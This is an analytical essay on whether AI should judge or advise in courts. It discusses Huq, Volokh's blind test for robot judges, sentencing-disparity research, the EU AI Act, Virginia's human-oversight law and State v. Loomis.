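Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that considerations like these don't justify a general right to a human decision, which European data protection law already recognises in some form. He has in mind welfare benefits and other state decisions as well as punishment.

He first asks what such a right could mean. People choose a program's goal, its design and the data it learns from, so no decision is purely a machine's. For the right to mean anything, it must therefore require a person to consider the case after the machine has dealt with it. He then looks for a reason the state would owe anyone that later check.

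Huq finds no support for this argument in accuracy. The standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt accepts that courts will sometimes convict innocent people, so he argues that an error isn't a wrong in itself and that Taylor's complaint should be that the system was badly designed or run. A human check might also add more errors than it removes. His example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. The Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, and differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply.

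He also doesn't think the state always owes people reasons. Trial judges rule on objections without explanation, and the Supreme Court declines most appeals the same way. Mercy can't be the basis of a right either, since nobody is entitled to it.

Huq considers more carefully the complaint that machines treat people as members of a group. He borrows an example about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out, and believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because they see it. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

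Convicting the robber because most men with his record and address are guilty would be like relying on the owner's belief, while relying on the cashier's identification would be like trusting the friend. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when a court decides who committed a crime. If courts punished people based on group statistics, obeying the law would not protect anyone, and punishment would no longer deter crime. But he sees no such problem with forecasts, including those used in bail and parole decisions. He also notes that a machine can consider individual evidence and that people often rely on generalisations.

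These arguments are persuasive against a right that covers every kind of decision, but they are much weaker against a standing argument limited to punishment. In a footnote, Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to the claim that the state's moral authority depends on personal participation in legal processes. He says only that he doesn't find the claim compelling as a general matter. He also allows that machines may be unsuited to decisions whose central purpose is to allocate blame, which plainly include sentencing the robber.

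Huq would not let machines make morally charged decisions, but his reason is technical. He wrote in 2020 about machine-learning tools that made predictions, and a more capable machine would weaken his reason without affecting the argument that only a person has the standing to judge a person. For the decisions he thinks machines can make, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect due process, privacy and equality.

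The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's view that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines the purposes of the European right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and finds that it has achieved none of them. Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency by other means. This is a serious criticism of the right as a legal tool, but the right's failure to protect people's dignity does not show that machine judgment is compatible with dignity.

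### Whether people find machine judges fair

Some opponents of machine judges say that the public would never regard them as fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) tested this in two experiments with American adults. In the first, each participant read one story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In some versions he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera. In others he wanted bail after the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the rest he awaited sentencing for manslaughter, because a bank teller had died of a heart attack when he waved a gun at her during a robbery. John always lost, and in the manslaughter story he received the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

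The researchers randomly varied three other details:

- Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or did not. With an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and could assess his credibility and emotions.
- The decision was either easy to understand or too complex to describe simply. In the easy version, anyone could follow a flowchart and see how much each factor had counted.

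Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail story and a larger sample, mainly to check whether a hearing or an understandable decision raised fairness ratings more for human decision-makers than for machines.

| | First experiment (September 2020) | Second experiment (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 1,710 | 5,086 |
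| Effect of an algorithm replacing a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Effect of an understandable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People thought the machine was less fair, by about half a point. The researchers found that this gap did not differ significantly between the stories, even though they included both a manslaughter sentence and a camera refund.

A hearing and an understandable decision raised the ratings of human and machine judges by amounts that did not differ significantly, so the human is still rated higher if both judges offer both things. But in the second experiment the two improvements add up to 0.582, almost exactly the gap between human and machine. A machine that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision would thus score about the same as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is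 relevant to courts that decide some matters on paper, but it would do little for the robber, who already gets a hearing.

The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker had considered the facts for 27.3%. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a chance to speak for only 2%. So participants seem to have objected mostly because they thought the machine would do the job badly, even though the story described it as very accurate. These percentages rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify. Even if they can be added together, they leave nearly 30% of the gap unexplained, and some of that might be a feeling that machines should not judge people.

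The experiments also took place before ChatGPT existed, and people who now talk to language models every day may rate a hearing conducted by one differently. Participants read about a stranger's case, which is very different from waiting for their own sentence.

Newer surveys could fix those problems, but they could not settle whether the standing argument is sound. Many white Southerners in 1930 would wrongly have called an all-white jury fair. The question about procedure also leaves out part of the argument, since someone could think that a machine had treated John impartially and still deny that it had any right to send him to prison.

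Public opinion does matter to some of the argument's premises. If punishment is a message, it fails when the robber and the cashier see the sentence as a meaningless printout. There may also be practical harm, since some psychologists believe that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence.

Huq expects that what seems dehumanising today may strike our children as "merely sensible and mundane". He may well be right, but a survey finding that they considered automated decisions fair would not show whether they had got used to a wrong, as the standing argument implies, or got over a prejudice.

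## The argument for automated judgment

Supporters of automated judgment care more about how well defendants fare than about who decides. They compare the machine with the judge a defendant would really get, who may be tired, harsh or months behind with her cases. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, makes the fullest case in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), a thought experiment he wrote when no program could write a decent legal argument. It is less hypothetical now that GPT-5 has outscored human judges at applying a legal rule in one experiment.

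### A blind test for judges

Volokh would assess a judge's output and ignore how the judge produces it. He thinks courts should use a program that writes sound judgments, just as doctors should use one that diagnoses illness reliably, whether or not anyone calls either program intelligent. The judging program would have to give written reasons, because it has no character or reputation for people to trust.

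He calls his test the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. For a program that might replace trial judges, it would work roughly like this:

1. The organisers recruit about ten average trial judges.
2. The judges and the program all write opinions on the same ten or so cases.
3. A panel of experts, such as ten retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which.
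4. The panellists say which opinions persuade them that the result is right.
5. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, it passes.

John Henry beat the drill, but Volokh points out that the railway could not hire a whole team of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the workers it would replace. A program for a supreme court would face stronger competition, because the organisers would compare it with experienced appeal judges.

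He chose persuasion as the measure because people disagree about which decisions are fair or correct, and one person may find several answers defensible. A panellist can still say whether an opinion persuaded her. To count as persuaded, she must end up agreeing with the result, not just admiring the opinion's craftsmanship.

The program would also use persuasion to reach its decision. For each possible result *r*, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could, *M(r)*. It would then estimate how persuasive the panel would find that opinion, *P(M(r))*, and choose the result whose opinion scored highest. In the robber's case, it would write one opinion holding that a pistol with no firing pin is a "firearm" and another holding that it isn't, and issue the one with the higher score.

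Questions of fact need a different test, because they have right answers. Volokh suggests showing the program and the judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later. On forecasts, one study of bail in New York estimated that a program could have jailed far fewer defendants with no rise in crime. But *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* argues that it is hard to show that a machine is more accurate than a judge in any area of law, including bail.

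Volokh suggests that a program that passed the test might first draft opinions for human judges, or settle disputes between businesses that had agreed to use it, before it decided cases as a judge. If judges almost never needed to change its drafts, they could stop checking each one, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work after making her a partner. He thinks the United States would have to amend its constitution before allowing this.

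Volokh answers the capacity argument by saying that the panel can look for whatever it values. If it asks for the most compassionate sentences and the program wins, defendants will get compassionate judgments from a judge that feels no compassion. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* disagrees, arguing that an AI ruling would be deficient as a legal decision even if nobody could tell it from a human one, because a system that works by correlation does not respond to reasons. Volokh imagines two machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules that people have programmed, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. Most defendants would probably agree with him, although someone who accepts the standing argument could agree too and still object to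 both machines.

The test could miss inconsistent sentencing. A good writer can make four years look right for one robber and six years look right for another who did almost the same thing. A panel that reads one case at a time might accept both, and the program would pass while being as inconsistent as the judges it replaced. The organisers could deal with this by including pairs of nearly identical cases. Volokh proposes a similar check for prejudice, in which the program judges the same case twice, with only a witness's race or sex changed, and is made to forget the first version in between. This is an advantage over human judges, who would remember the first version.

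Biases that the panellists share are harder to correct for. If retired judges tend to believe apologies from well-spoken defendants, they will be persuaded by opinions that treat such apologies as sincere. Volokh admits that evaluators have biases, but replies that the people who choose human judges have them too.

### Like offenders, unlike sentences

The main complaint against human judges is that a defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets. American reformers were making this complaint by the 1970s, when a study of federal judges found that a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Congress responded with the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. The guidelines gave judges a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. *United States v. Booker* made them advisory in 2005, and *Kimbrough*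 and *Gall* gave judges still more freedom in 2007.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied whether judges' sentences diverged more after the federal guidelines became advisory, using records of more than 600,000 federal defendants from 2000 to 2009. She relied on courthouses that assign cases to judges at random. Judges in the same courthouse should get a similar mix of offenders over time, so a lasting difference between their average sentences must come from the judges.

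Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months in prison. After *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, the figure was 5.3 months. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh. In the later period, the gap between a judge one standard deviation harsher than average and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would be 10.6 months.

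These figures probably understate how much the choice of judge matters, because they compare averages. One judge might be hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters, and a colleague the reverse. If their averages were the same, this method would show no difference between them, even though the first judge would treat a robber more harshly.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, also found differences between judges in more recent sentences, up to December 2020. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* reports that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of federal courthouses. There was no difference in seven of the 159 courthouses compared. TRAC acknowledges that special circumstances might explain some of the gaps.

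A single program could remove this kind of luck, though engineers would first have to control the randomness with which language models normally choose their words. But prosecutors would still choose the charges. The published version of Yang's study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), found that prosecutors are probably a major source of disparity. They seem to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence in some eligible cases and not others, depending partly on who the judge is. If a program did the sentencing, they could no longer react to individual judges, but they could still decide whether to charge the robber with using a firearm, and they would know exactly how much that charge would add to the sentence.

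### Parole decisions and meal breaks

A much more famous study, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight experienced judges in Israel, whose two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. After a break, the share returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions wears judges down, so they fall back on the easy answer of leaving the prisoner where he is.

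A program that never tires would be an obvious improvement if tiredness caused the pattern, but the cases were not heard in random order, which could also explain it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last within each group. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

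Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed to another cause. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would produce some of the same decline without being tired. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect. Fatigue may still contribute, but the fall in favourable rulings from 65% to almost nothing is poor evidence of how much. Yang's result is more reliable evidence against human judges, because random assignment removes the problem of case order. Judges' feelings about a defendant may also make their decisions less consistent.

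### Delay, cost and access

Even a consistent judge is of little use to people who cannot get a hearing. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019. The Ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that the median age of an open case rose by 23 days, or 14%, in the year to December 2025, which implies a median of a little over six months.

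The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) reported that the backlog fell in the first quarter of the year, for the first time since 2023, and questioned the government's case for restricting jury trials. But the backlog grew again in the next three months, when the Crown Court received 28,234 cases and completed 27,837.

If the robber denied the charge and did not get bail, he would wait for his trial in prison. A court that convicted him would normally count that time towards his sentence, but if it acquitted him, he could not get the months back. On bail, he would have trouble taking a long-term job or a tenancy. The cashier would have to keep the robbery fresh in her mind to testify, when she would rather forget it. If she withdrew, a guilty man might go free. Delay can also hurt an innocent defendant, whose alibi may depend on what a neighbour remembers about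 an ordinary day.

A program could read the robber's file and draft a sentence in minutes, at very little cost. That would do little for Crown Court trials, because juries decide them and judges' thinking time isn't the main cause of delay. In the second quarter of 2026, 25% of trials were "ineffective", meaning that they could not go ahead on the day and the court had to reschedule them. Software cannot supply a missing witness or barrister, but it could save more time in decisions that one official makes largely from documents, such as many sentences after a guilty plea. The magistrates' courts, which have no juries, had another 380,230 open cases.

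Volokh thinks technology is the only realistic way to give many more people access to expensive services such as a lawyer's. The robber may have no lawyer at his parole hearing, and the Israeli figures give an idea of how much that could reduce his chance of release, though prisoners with lawyers may also have had stronger cases. A program built to Volokh's design would have to write the best possible opinion in favour of release before it could refuse him, so he would have a good argument on his side even if he could not make one himself.

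### Equitable and codified justice

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 where elected representatives write the laws and a state language model, "Judge.AI", applies them. Citizens can ask it in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, must welcome such a system or admit that they aren't textualists.

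Critics worry that courts would come to value only what such a system does well. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), contrast two ideals. "Equitable justice" relies on discretionary moral judgment fitted to the particular case, as when a judge takes eight months off a robber's sentence because she believes his apology. "Codified justice" puts standard treatment ahead of discretion, as when a table takes a third off for any early guilty plea. Every legal system mixes the two, but they predict that AI will shift the balance towards codified justice.

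Re and Solow-Niederman expect this to happen even if nobody argues that discretion is bad. A review on Jotwell, a website about new legal scholarship, explains that codified justice is cheaper. Companies selling the software will advertise the savings, and lawmakers may then rewrite the law to suit the software. Their example is the old rule that a killing can be murder if the killer had a "malignant heart". If a program could handle every other part of a murder case, that moral question would begin to look inefficient, and a legislature might replace it with something easier to measure.

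The Jotwell review compares this with video refereeing in football. Officials treat the video as decisive on whether the ball crossed the line, but the referee keeps the final say on penalties, which depend partly on what seems fair. But once the video exists, everyone may be tempted to treat penalties as a question of measurement too.

Supporters have a better reply now than they had in 2019. Because a language model can take in the whole file, even a letter from the robber's mother, the law need not reduce a case to a few measurable facts. The model might fit the sentence to the robber more closely than a judge who has only ten minutes for the case. But the financial pressure would remain, and a ministry that wants sentences it can predict and defend may well instruct the model to ignore the letter. Re and Solow-Niederman think the most promising response is for government to play a larger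 role in shaping the market for these systems, but that helps only if the government wants to preserve discretion.

### One mistake in every court

A bad judge can mistreat only the defendants who come before her. Volokh recognises that one successful program might decide all the cases in a jurisdiction, so a flaw in it would affect every defendant there. An attacker would gain far more by hacking the program than by bribing one judge. Lawyers might also discover that certain irrelevant words made the program rule for their clients, and use those words in every case.

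He suggests having several independently designed programs vote, as engineers do in systems where an error would be dangerous. Suppose three programs each misread one statute in ten, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Developers train language models on much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap a good deal, and the error rate would lie between those figures.

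Supporters of automated judgment can fairly say that scattered errors are no less harmful than uniform ones. Giving one robber two years too many does not make up for giving another two years too few. Engineers can also correct a uniform error for everybody once someone finds it. But people often find errors because judges disagree. If every court adds five years for a broken pistol, no defendant can point to a judge who refused.

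When Derrick Kimbrough was sentenced, the federal guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. They called for at least 19 years in his case, but the judge thought the ratio unjust and gave him 15. In *Kimbrough*, the Supreme Court upheld the judge's freedom to disagree with the ratio. Yang's method counts such disagreement as disparity, so some of the increase she found may consist of judges refusing to follow a bad rule. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of the federal judges surveyed said that advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% chose the old mandatory ones.

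A supporter of automation would answer that Congress should have changed the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine for everyone. A man whose judge followed the guidelines served extra years because of which judge he happened to get, and that kind of luck is the complaint against human judges. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010, but until then a program that faithfully applied the guidelines would have given every defendant the harsher sentence.

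Volokh's own design is more flexible, because he would rerun the test about every three years and let the panel choose a program whose approach it preferred. Panellists who disliked the ratio could pick a program that departed from it. But they would first have to realise that something was wrong, without recent sentences from dissenting judges to help them.

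## The argument for machine advice and human decision

If a court system replaced its judges with one program, it would have nobody left to disagree with the program. Keeping the judges and using the program to advise them avoids this. Courts or legislatures on three continents have adopted some version of this approach.

The case for it rests on a division of labour. A judge may remember a few dozen robberies, mostly recent ones of her own, while a program can compare the robber with thousands of offenders. It can also apply the law very consistently. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. It reached the result defined as legally correct in every run, against 52% for federal judges in an earlier experiment with the same case. (They doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because one of the legal tests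 was loose enough to allow more than one answer.)

The judge decides the questions that the law leaves open. Posner and Saran (2026) argue in *Judge AI* that few important disputes depend on a single measurable factor, and that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. A person can also be held responsible for the result, which matters to anyone who accepts the moral case for a human judge. In a case that could go either way, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School. This reason applies even if the judge is no more accurate than a computer.

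### Three ways to divide the work

Judges already see risk scores before they decide. A program could go further and recommend 48 months for the robber, with a list of similar cases. The judge could still impose any sentence the statute allows, but she would start from 48 and would probably feel that 30 months needed more explaining than 46. Designers could reduce this effect by giving her a range, or the similar cases without a number. Even a summary is a kind of advice, because cutting 300 pages to three determines what she reads.

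A program could instead check the judge's work after she has drafted her judgment. Suppose she gives the robber five years. The program might report that four-fifths of similar robbers got shorter sentences, or that her draft never deals with the missing firing pin. She could then change the term, or keep it and explain why. This leaves more to her discretion, because she forms her own view of the apology before she sees any number.

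Having the program check a sentence afterwards saves no time, and a judge who has already decided on five years may defend that decision out of pride. Somebody also has to define "similar". If the definition includes age and criminal record but not remorse, the program will flag a sentence as unusual whenever a judge reduces it for a sincere apology. Judges might eventually stop making such reductions to avoid having to explain them.

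Posner and Saran suggest a third arrangement, in which AI decides some cases and human judges review its decisions. AI would decide only low-stakes disputes that a court can resolve by applying rules mechanically, and only where a social consensus supports doing so. Because that consensus may not last, they want human judges to keep ultimate control. A possible model is judicial review of administrative action, in which courts examine decisions made by government agencies.

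Several lawyers have proposed similar limits. *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith, an English High Court judge, sees scope for AI to decide traffic and parking disputes. *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* (So, 2026) reports that Vos thinks people may come to prefer AI for minor disputes. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, the legal commentator David Lat says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket, and he suggests trying AI in minor cases if all parties consent.

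Karsai (2024), in *The Use of Algorithms to Support Judicial Decision-Making in Criminal Matters*, splits a criminal trial into its separate decisions and draws the line in much the same place. She would let software check that a judgment contains its compulsory parts, and perhaps sentence petty crimes if people can put the relevant factors on a clear scale. She would not let it decide guilt or interpret the law. She argues that AI cannot understand the meaning of legal texts, a claim that is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. She also argues that a criminal court must be convinced of guilt, which is different from finding it statistically probable, and this objection doesn't depend on the technology.

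When a machine decides minor matters, only the reviewing judge has any discretion, and how much she has depends on the kind of review. If she considers every case afresh, the machine saves little work. If she considers only the cases in which someone complains, many people will pay a small fine rather than argue, even when the machine was wrong. If she can overturn only unreasonable decisions, she must accept the machine's choice between two reasonable answers.

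### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, permits machine advice to judges but regulates it. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Systems used in these ways must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Recital 61 adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", though a recital only explains the purpose of an EU law and is not binding by itself. In a 2021 resolution, as Karsai recounts, the European Parliament had called for a ban on using AI to propose judicial decisions.

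Developers cannot escape the high-risk category just by adding a person to the process, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). What counts is the purpose of the system. The draft and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* give examples:

| What the system does | Treatment under the Act |
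|---|---|
| Estimates for a criminal court whether a defendant will reoffend | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment, even in a small claim | High-risk |
| Suggests how earlier cases apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Points out factual questions that a judge's finished draft has missed | Exempt, if it does not suggest the answers |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Exempt |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category |

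The Act is therefore stricter about advice given before a decision than about some checks made afterwards. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces Article 6(3), which also exempts systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. A program that flagged the robber's five-year sentence as unusually long might qualify, unless comparing him with other robbers counted as profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The high-risk duties for courts were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

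Article 5 outright bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police could not, for example, use software to mark a man as a future robber only because of his address and temperament.

However, the ban would do little to help the robber. The Commission's draft classifies risk scores for courts, parole and prisons as high-risk but lawful, because verifiable facts link the person to a crime. In his case, those facts concern the robbery he has committed, but a prediction of whether he will commit another could still be based largely on his age and record.

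The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make all decisions about bail, prosecution, guilt, sentence, probation and parole, and allows none "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Its definition of an AI tool covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which probably includes simple points-based scores. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools that are often biased and opaque, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

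The Senate committee's earlier text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) prohibited decisions made "solely on the basis of" an AI recommendation. The governor then sent the bill back with a recommendation to require human oversight, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The final law took effect on 1 July 2025.

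The committee's wording would at least have required a judge to have some reason of her own. "Involvement" could mean only reading and signing the recommendation, although the law also says that the decision must be hers. But the committee's stricter wording would have been hard to enforce, because a judge can nearly always name something else she considered. Defendants may challenge the use of a recommendation in any way existing law permits, but this gives them no new right to see how the program works.

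South Korea's Judicial AI Roadmap extends to some of the hardest decisions, those about sentencing and reoffending. MLex reports in *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* that an advisory panel to the judiciary has recommended gradually introducing AI to support criminal trials and sentencing, provided the technology is verified.

Choi and Oh argue that verification should begin before engineers finish the system. They want engineers and lawyers to design it together around three constitutional values: punishment in proportion to blame, the giving of reasons, and judicial independence. In Korean research on predicting judgments, they found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer.

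At a September 2026 conference on settling disputes outside court, two senior Indian judges took a similar position (IANS, *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker*, 2026). N V Anjaria of the Supreme Court said that AI could find patterns across hundreds of cases but could not decide what should happen in any one of them. Sunita Agarwal, chief justice of Gujarat's High Court, called for clear rules separating tasks suitable for AI from those reserved for human judgment.

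### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on machine advice is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. COMPAS rates people on a ten-point scale using 137 factors, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithms with Opaque Decision Processes*. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

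Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS scores at sentencing violated his right to due process. The maker of COMPAS kept the formula secret, so he could not examine how it had produced his scores. He also objected that the scores relied on data about groups, and that the formula used his sex as a factor.

The court rejected his challenge. It noted that the scores were based on public records and his own answers, which he could check. Judges could consider COMPAS when deciding, for example, whether an offender could safely live in the community under supervision. They could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they had to give other reasons that were enough to support the sentence.

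The court also required any report containing COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- the maker's trade secrecy prevents anyone from disclosing how the software weighs the factors;
- the scores use group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the software disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
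- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study checking its accuracy in Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

These warnings give a judge good reasons for caution, but they don't help her decide how much weight a score deserves. If the software rates a defendant eight out of ten, she still has to guess whether the true figure is eight or five. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, though an appeal court would have trouble telling which a judge had done. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and he may well have been right, but nobody could check his claim.

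### Rubber stamps and spoiled decisions

Opponents of automation fear that judges who receive recommendations will routinely approve them. If a judge gives a robber the recommended 48 months and he commits another robbery after his release, she can say that she followed the program. If she gives him 30 months and he does the same, people will ask why she ignored it. A judge with ten minutes for each case also has little time to question the recommendation. The program would then decide the sentence in practice, even though the judge has the legal authority. That could be worse than open automation, because a program that officially only advises may get less scrutiny than one that decides.

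Posner and Saran observe that a judge who had to follow a bail model would hardly be making a decision. A judge who was free to depart from it but never did would be little different. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this danger by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it and be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A judge who is aware of this tendency may still over-rely on the system, especially when short of time.

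Supporters of automation worry about the opposite, that a human will make the machine's better decision worse. Posner and Saran cite Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' New York bail study, which estimated that a model could safely cut jailing by 41.9%. State law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. If those judges could overrule the model, they would probably consider these factors again.

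A judge who overrides a program's yes-or-no decisions reduces the number of errors only if the program was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. The judge overrides 100 decisions, of which 30 were wrong and 70 were right. She corrects 30 errors and adds 70, so the total rises from 100 to 140. Even an excellent judge could fail to reduce errors if the program is right nine times out of ten.

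The calculation assumes that each decision has a right answer. Posner and Saran reply that New York's test was unusual, because most states tell judges to weigh several factors in bail decisions. They also suggest that partly subverting a statute may be a normal part of a judge's job, because it prevents absurd or unpopular results and so maintains public confidence. That description is generous to New York's judges. The law there was meant to exclude those other factors, and a defendant jailed because a judge disagreed with the legislature might reasonably prefer the model's decision.

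Both objections can apply to the same judge, unless she always agrees with the program. She could approve its mistakes when she is busy and overrule its good recommendations when a defendant annoys her. A judge advised by the program will do better than the program alone only if she departs from its advice mostly when it is wrong. Researchers have begun to study whether judges do this.

A court could more easily find out whether the program changed the judge's decision if the program checks her sentence afterwards, because there is then a record of what she wanted to do before she saw the recommendation. If the program advises first, the court has only her word that she would have decided the same way without it.

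## Does emotion inform or distort human decisions?

A judge who rejects a program's advice may be reacting to something she felt in the courtroom. Perhaps the robber's apology moved her, or his slouching during the cashier's statement annoyed her. Her sentence will be better than the program's only if such feelings are a good guide to the case.

Some lawyers think emotion informs decisions, and Nussbaum's account of pity supports this view. Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court called sensitivity to one's passionate responses a "desirable part of the judicial process". *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports that he credited one of his most famous opinions to empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits.

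They found almost no other judges who agreed with him. At her confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan said that "it's law all the way down", even in extremely close cases. The usual worry is that judges feel more for people whose views or lives resemble their own, and so apply the law differently to likeable people than to everyone else. When Rachlinski was a young lawyer, a judge asked him only whether his client was basically an 80-year-old widow. She was, and the judge ruled for her.

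These positions are mostly about different feelings, so they conflict less than they seem to. Pity for the cashier is a response to harm, which a sentencing judge must by law consider. Fondness for a widow is a response to a fact in the case that had no bearing on the motion. A judge may also bring a bad mood from home that is unrelated to the case. The hard cases are those in which lawyers disagree about whether a fact that arouses strong feeling is relevant. Among such facts, American courts have argued longest about the grief of a victim's family.

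### From Booth to Payne

In 1983 John Booth and an accomplice robbed an elderly couple, Irvin and Rose Bronstein, in their Baltimore home and stabbed them to death. Before sentencing Booth to death, the jury heard a report on the family's suffering, in which the couple's son said his parents had been "butchered like animals". In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) the Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four.

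Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, held that a jury choosing between life and death must focus on the defendant's own blame. A killer often knows nothing about the people his victim will leave behind, so their grief may have little to do with how wicked his choice was. Powell also thought that a defendant's life should not depend on whether the victim had relatives or how articulate they were. Evidence from the family would also be hard to answer, because the defendant's lawyer would have to attack the victim's character in front of them as they mourned. Powell feared that the family's opinions of the crime would only inflame the jury.

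The Court reversed itself four years later, after Powell and Brennan had retired. Pervis Payne had stabbed a young mother, Charisse Christopher, and her two-year-old daughter to death. Her three-year-old son, Nicholas, survived, and his grandmother told the jury that he cried for his mother and didn't seem to understand why she never came home. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), six justices upheld the death sentence and allowed such evidence.

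Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that criminal law has always punished people partly for harm they could not fully control. He borrowed an example from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Booth*, in which a bank robber who shoots at a guard can face execution if he kills him but not if the gun misfires. Rehnquist also thought that *Booth* had made capital sentencing one-sided. Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist had all spoken for him, while under *Booth* the jury would have heard nothing about the lives of the people he killed.

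Under *Payne*, a court must still exclude evidence so prejudicial that it makes the proceeding "fundamentally unfair". The decision also did not overturn the part of *Booth* that bars relatives from telling a capital jury what sentence they want.

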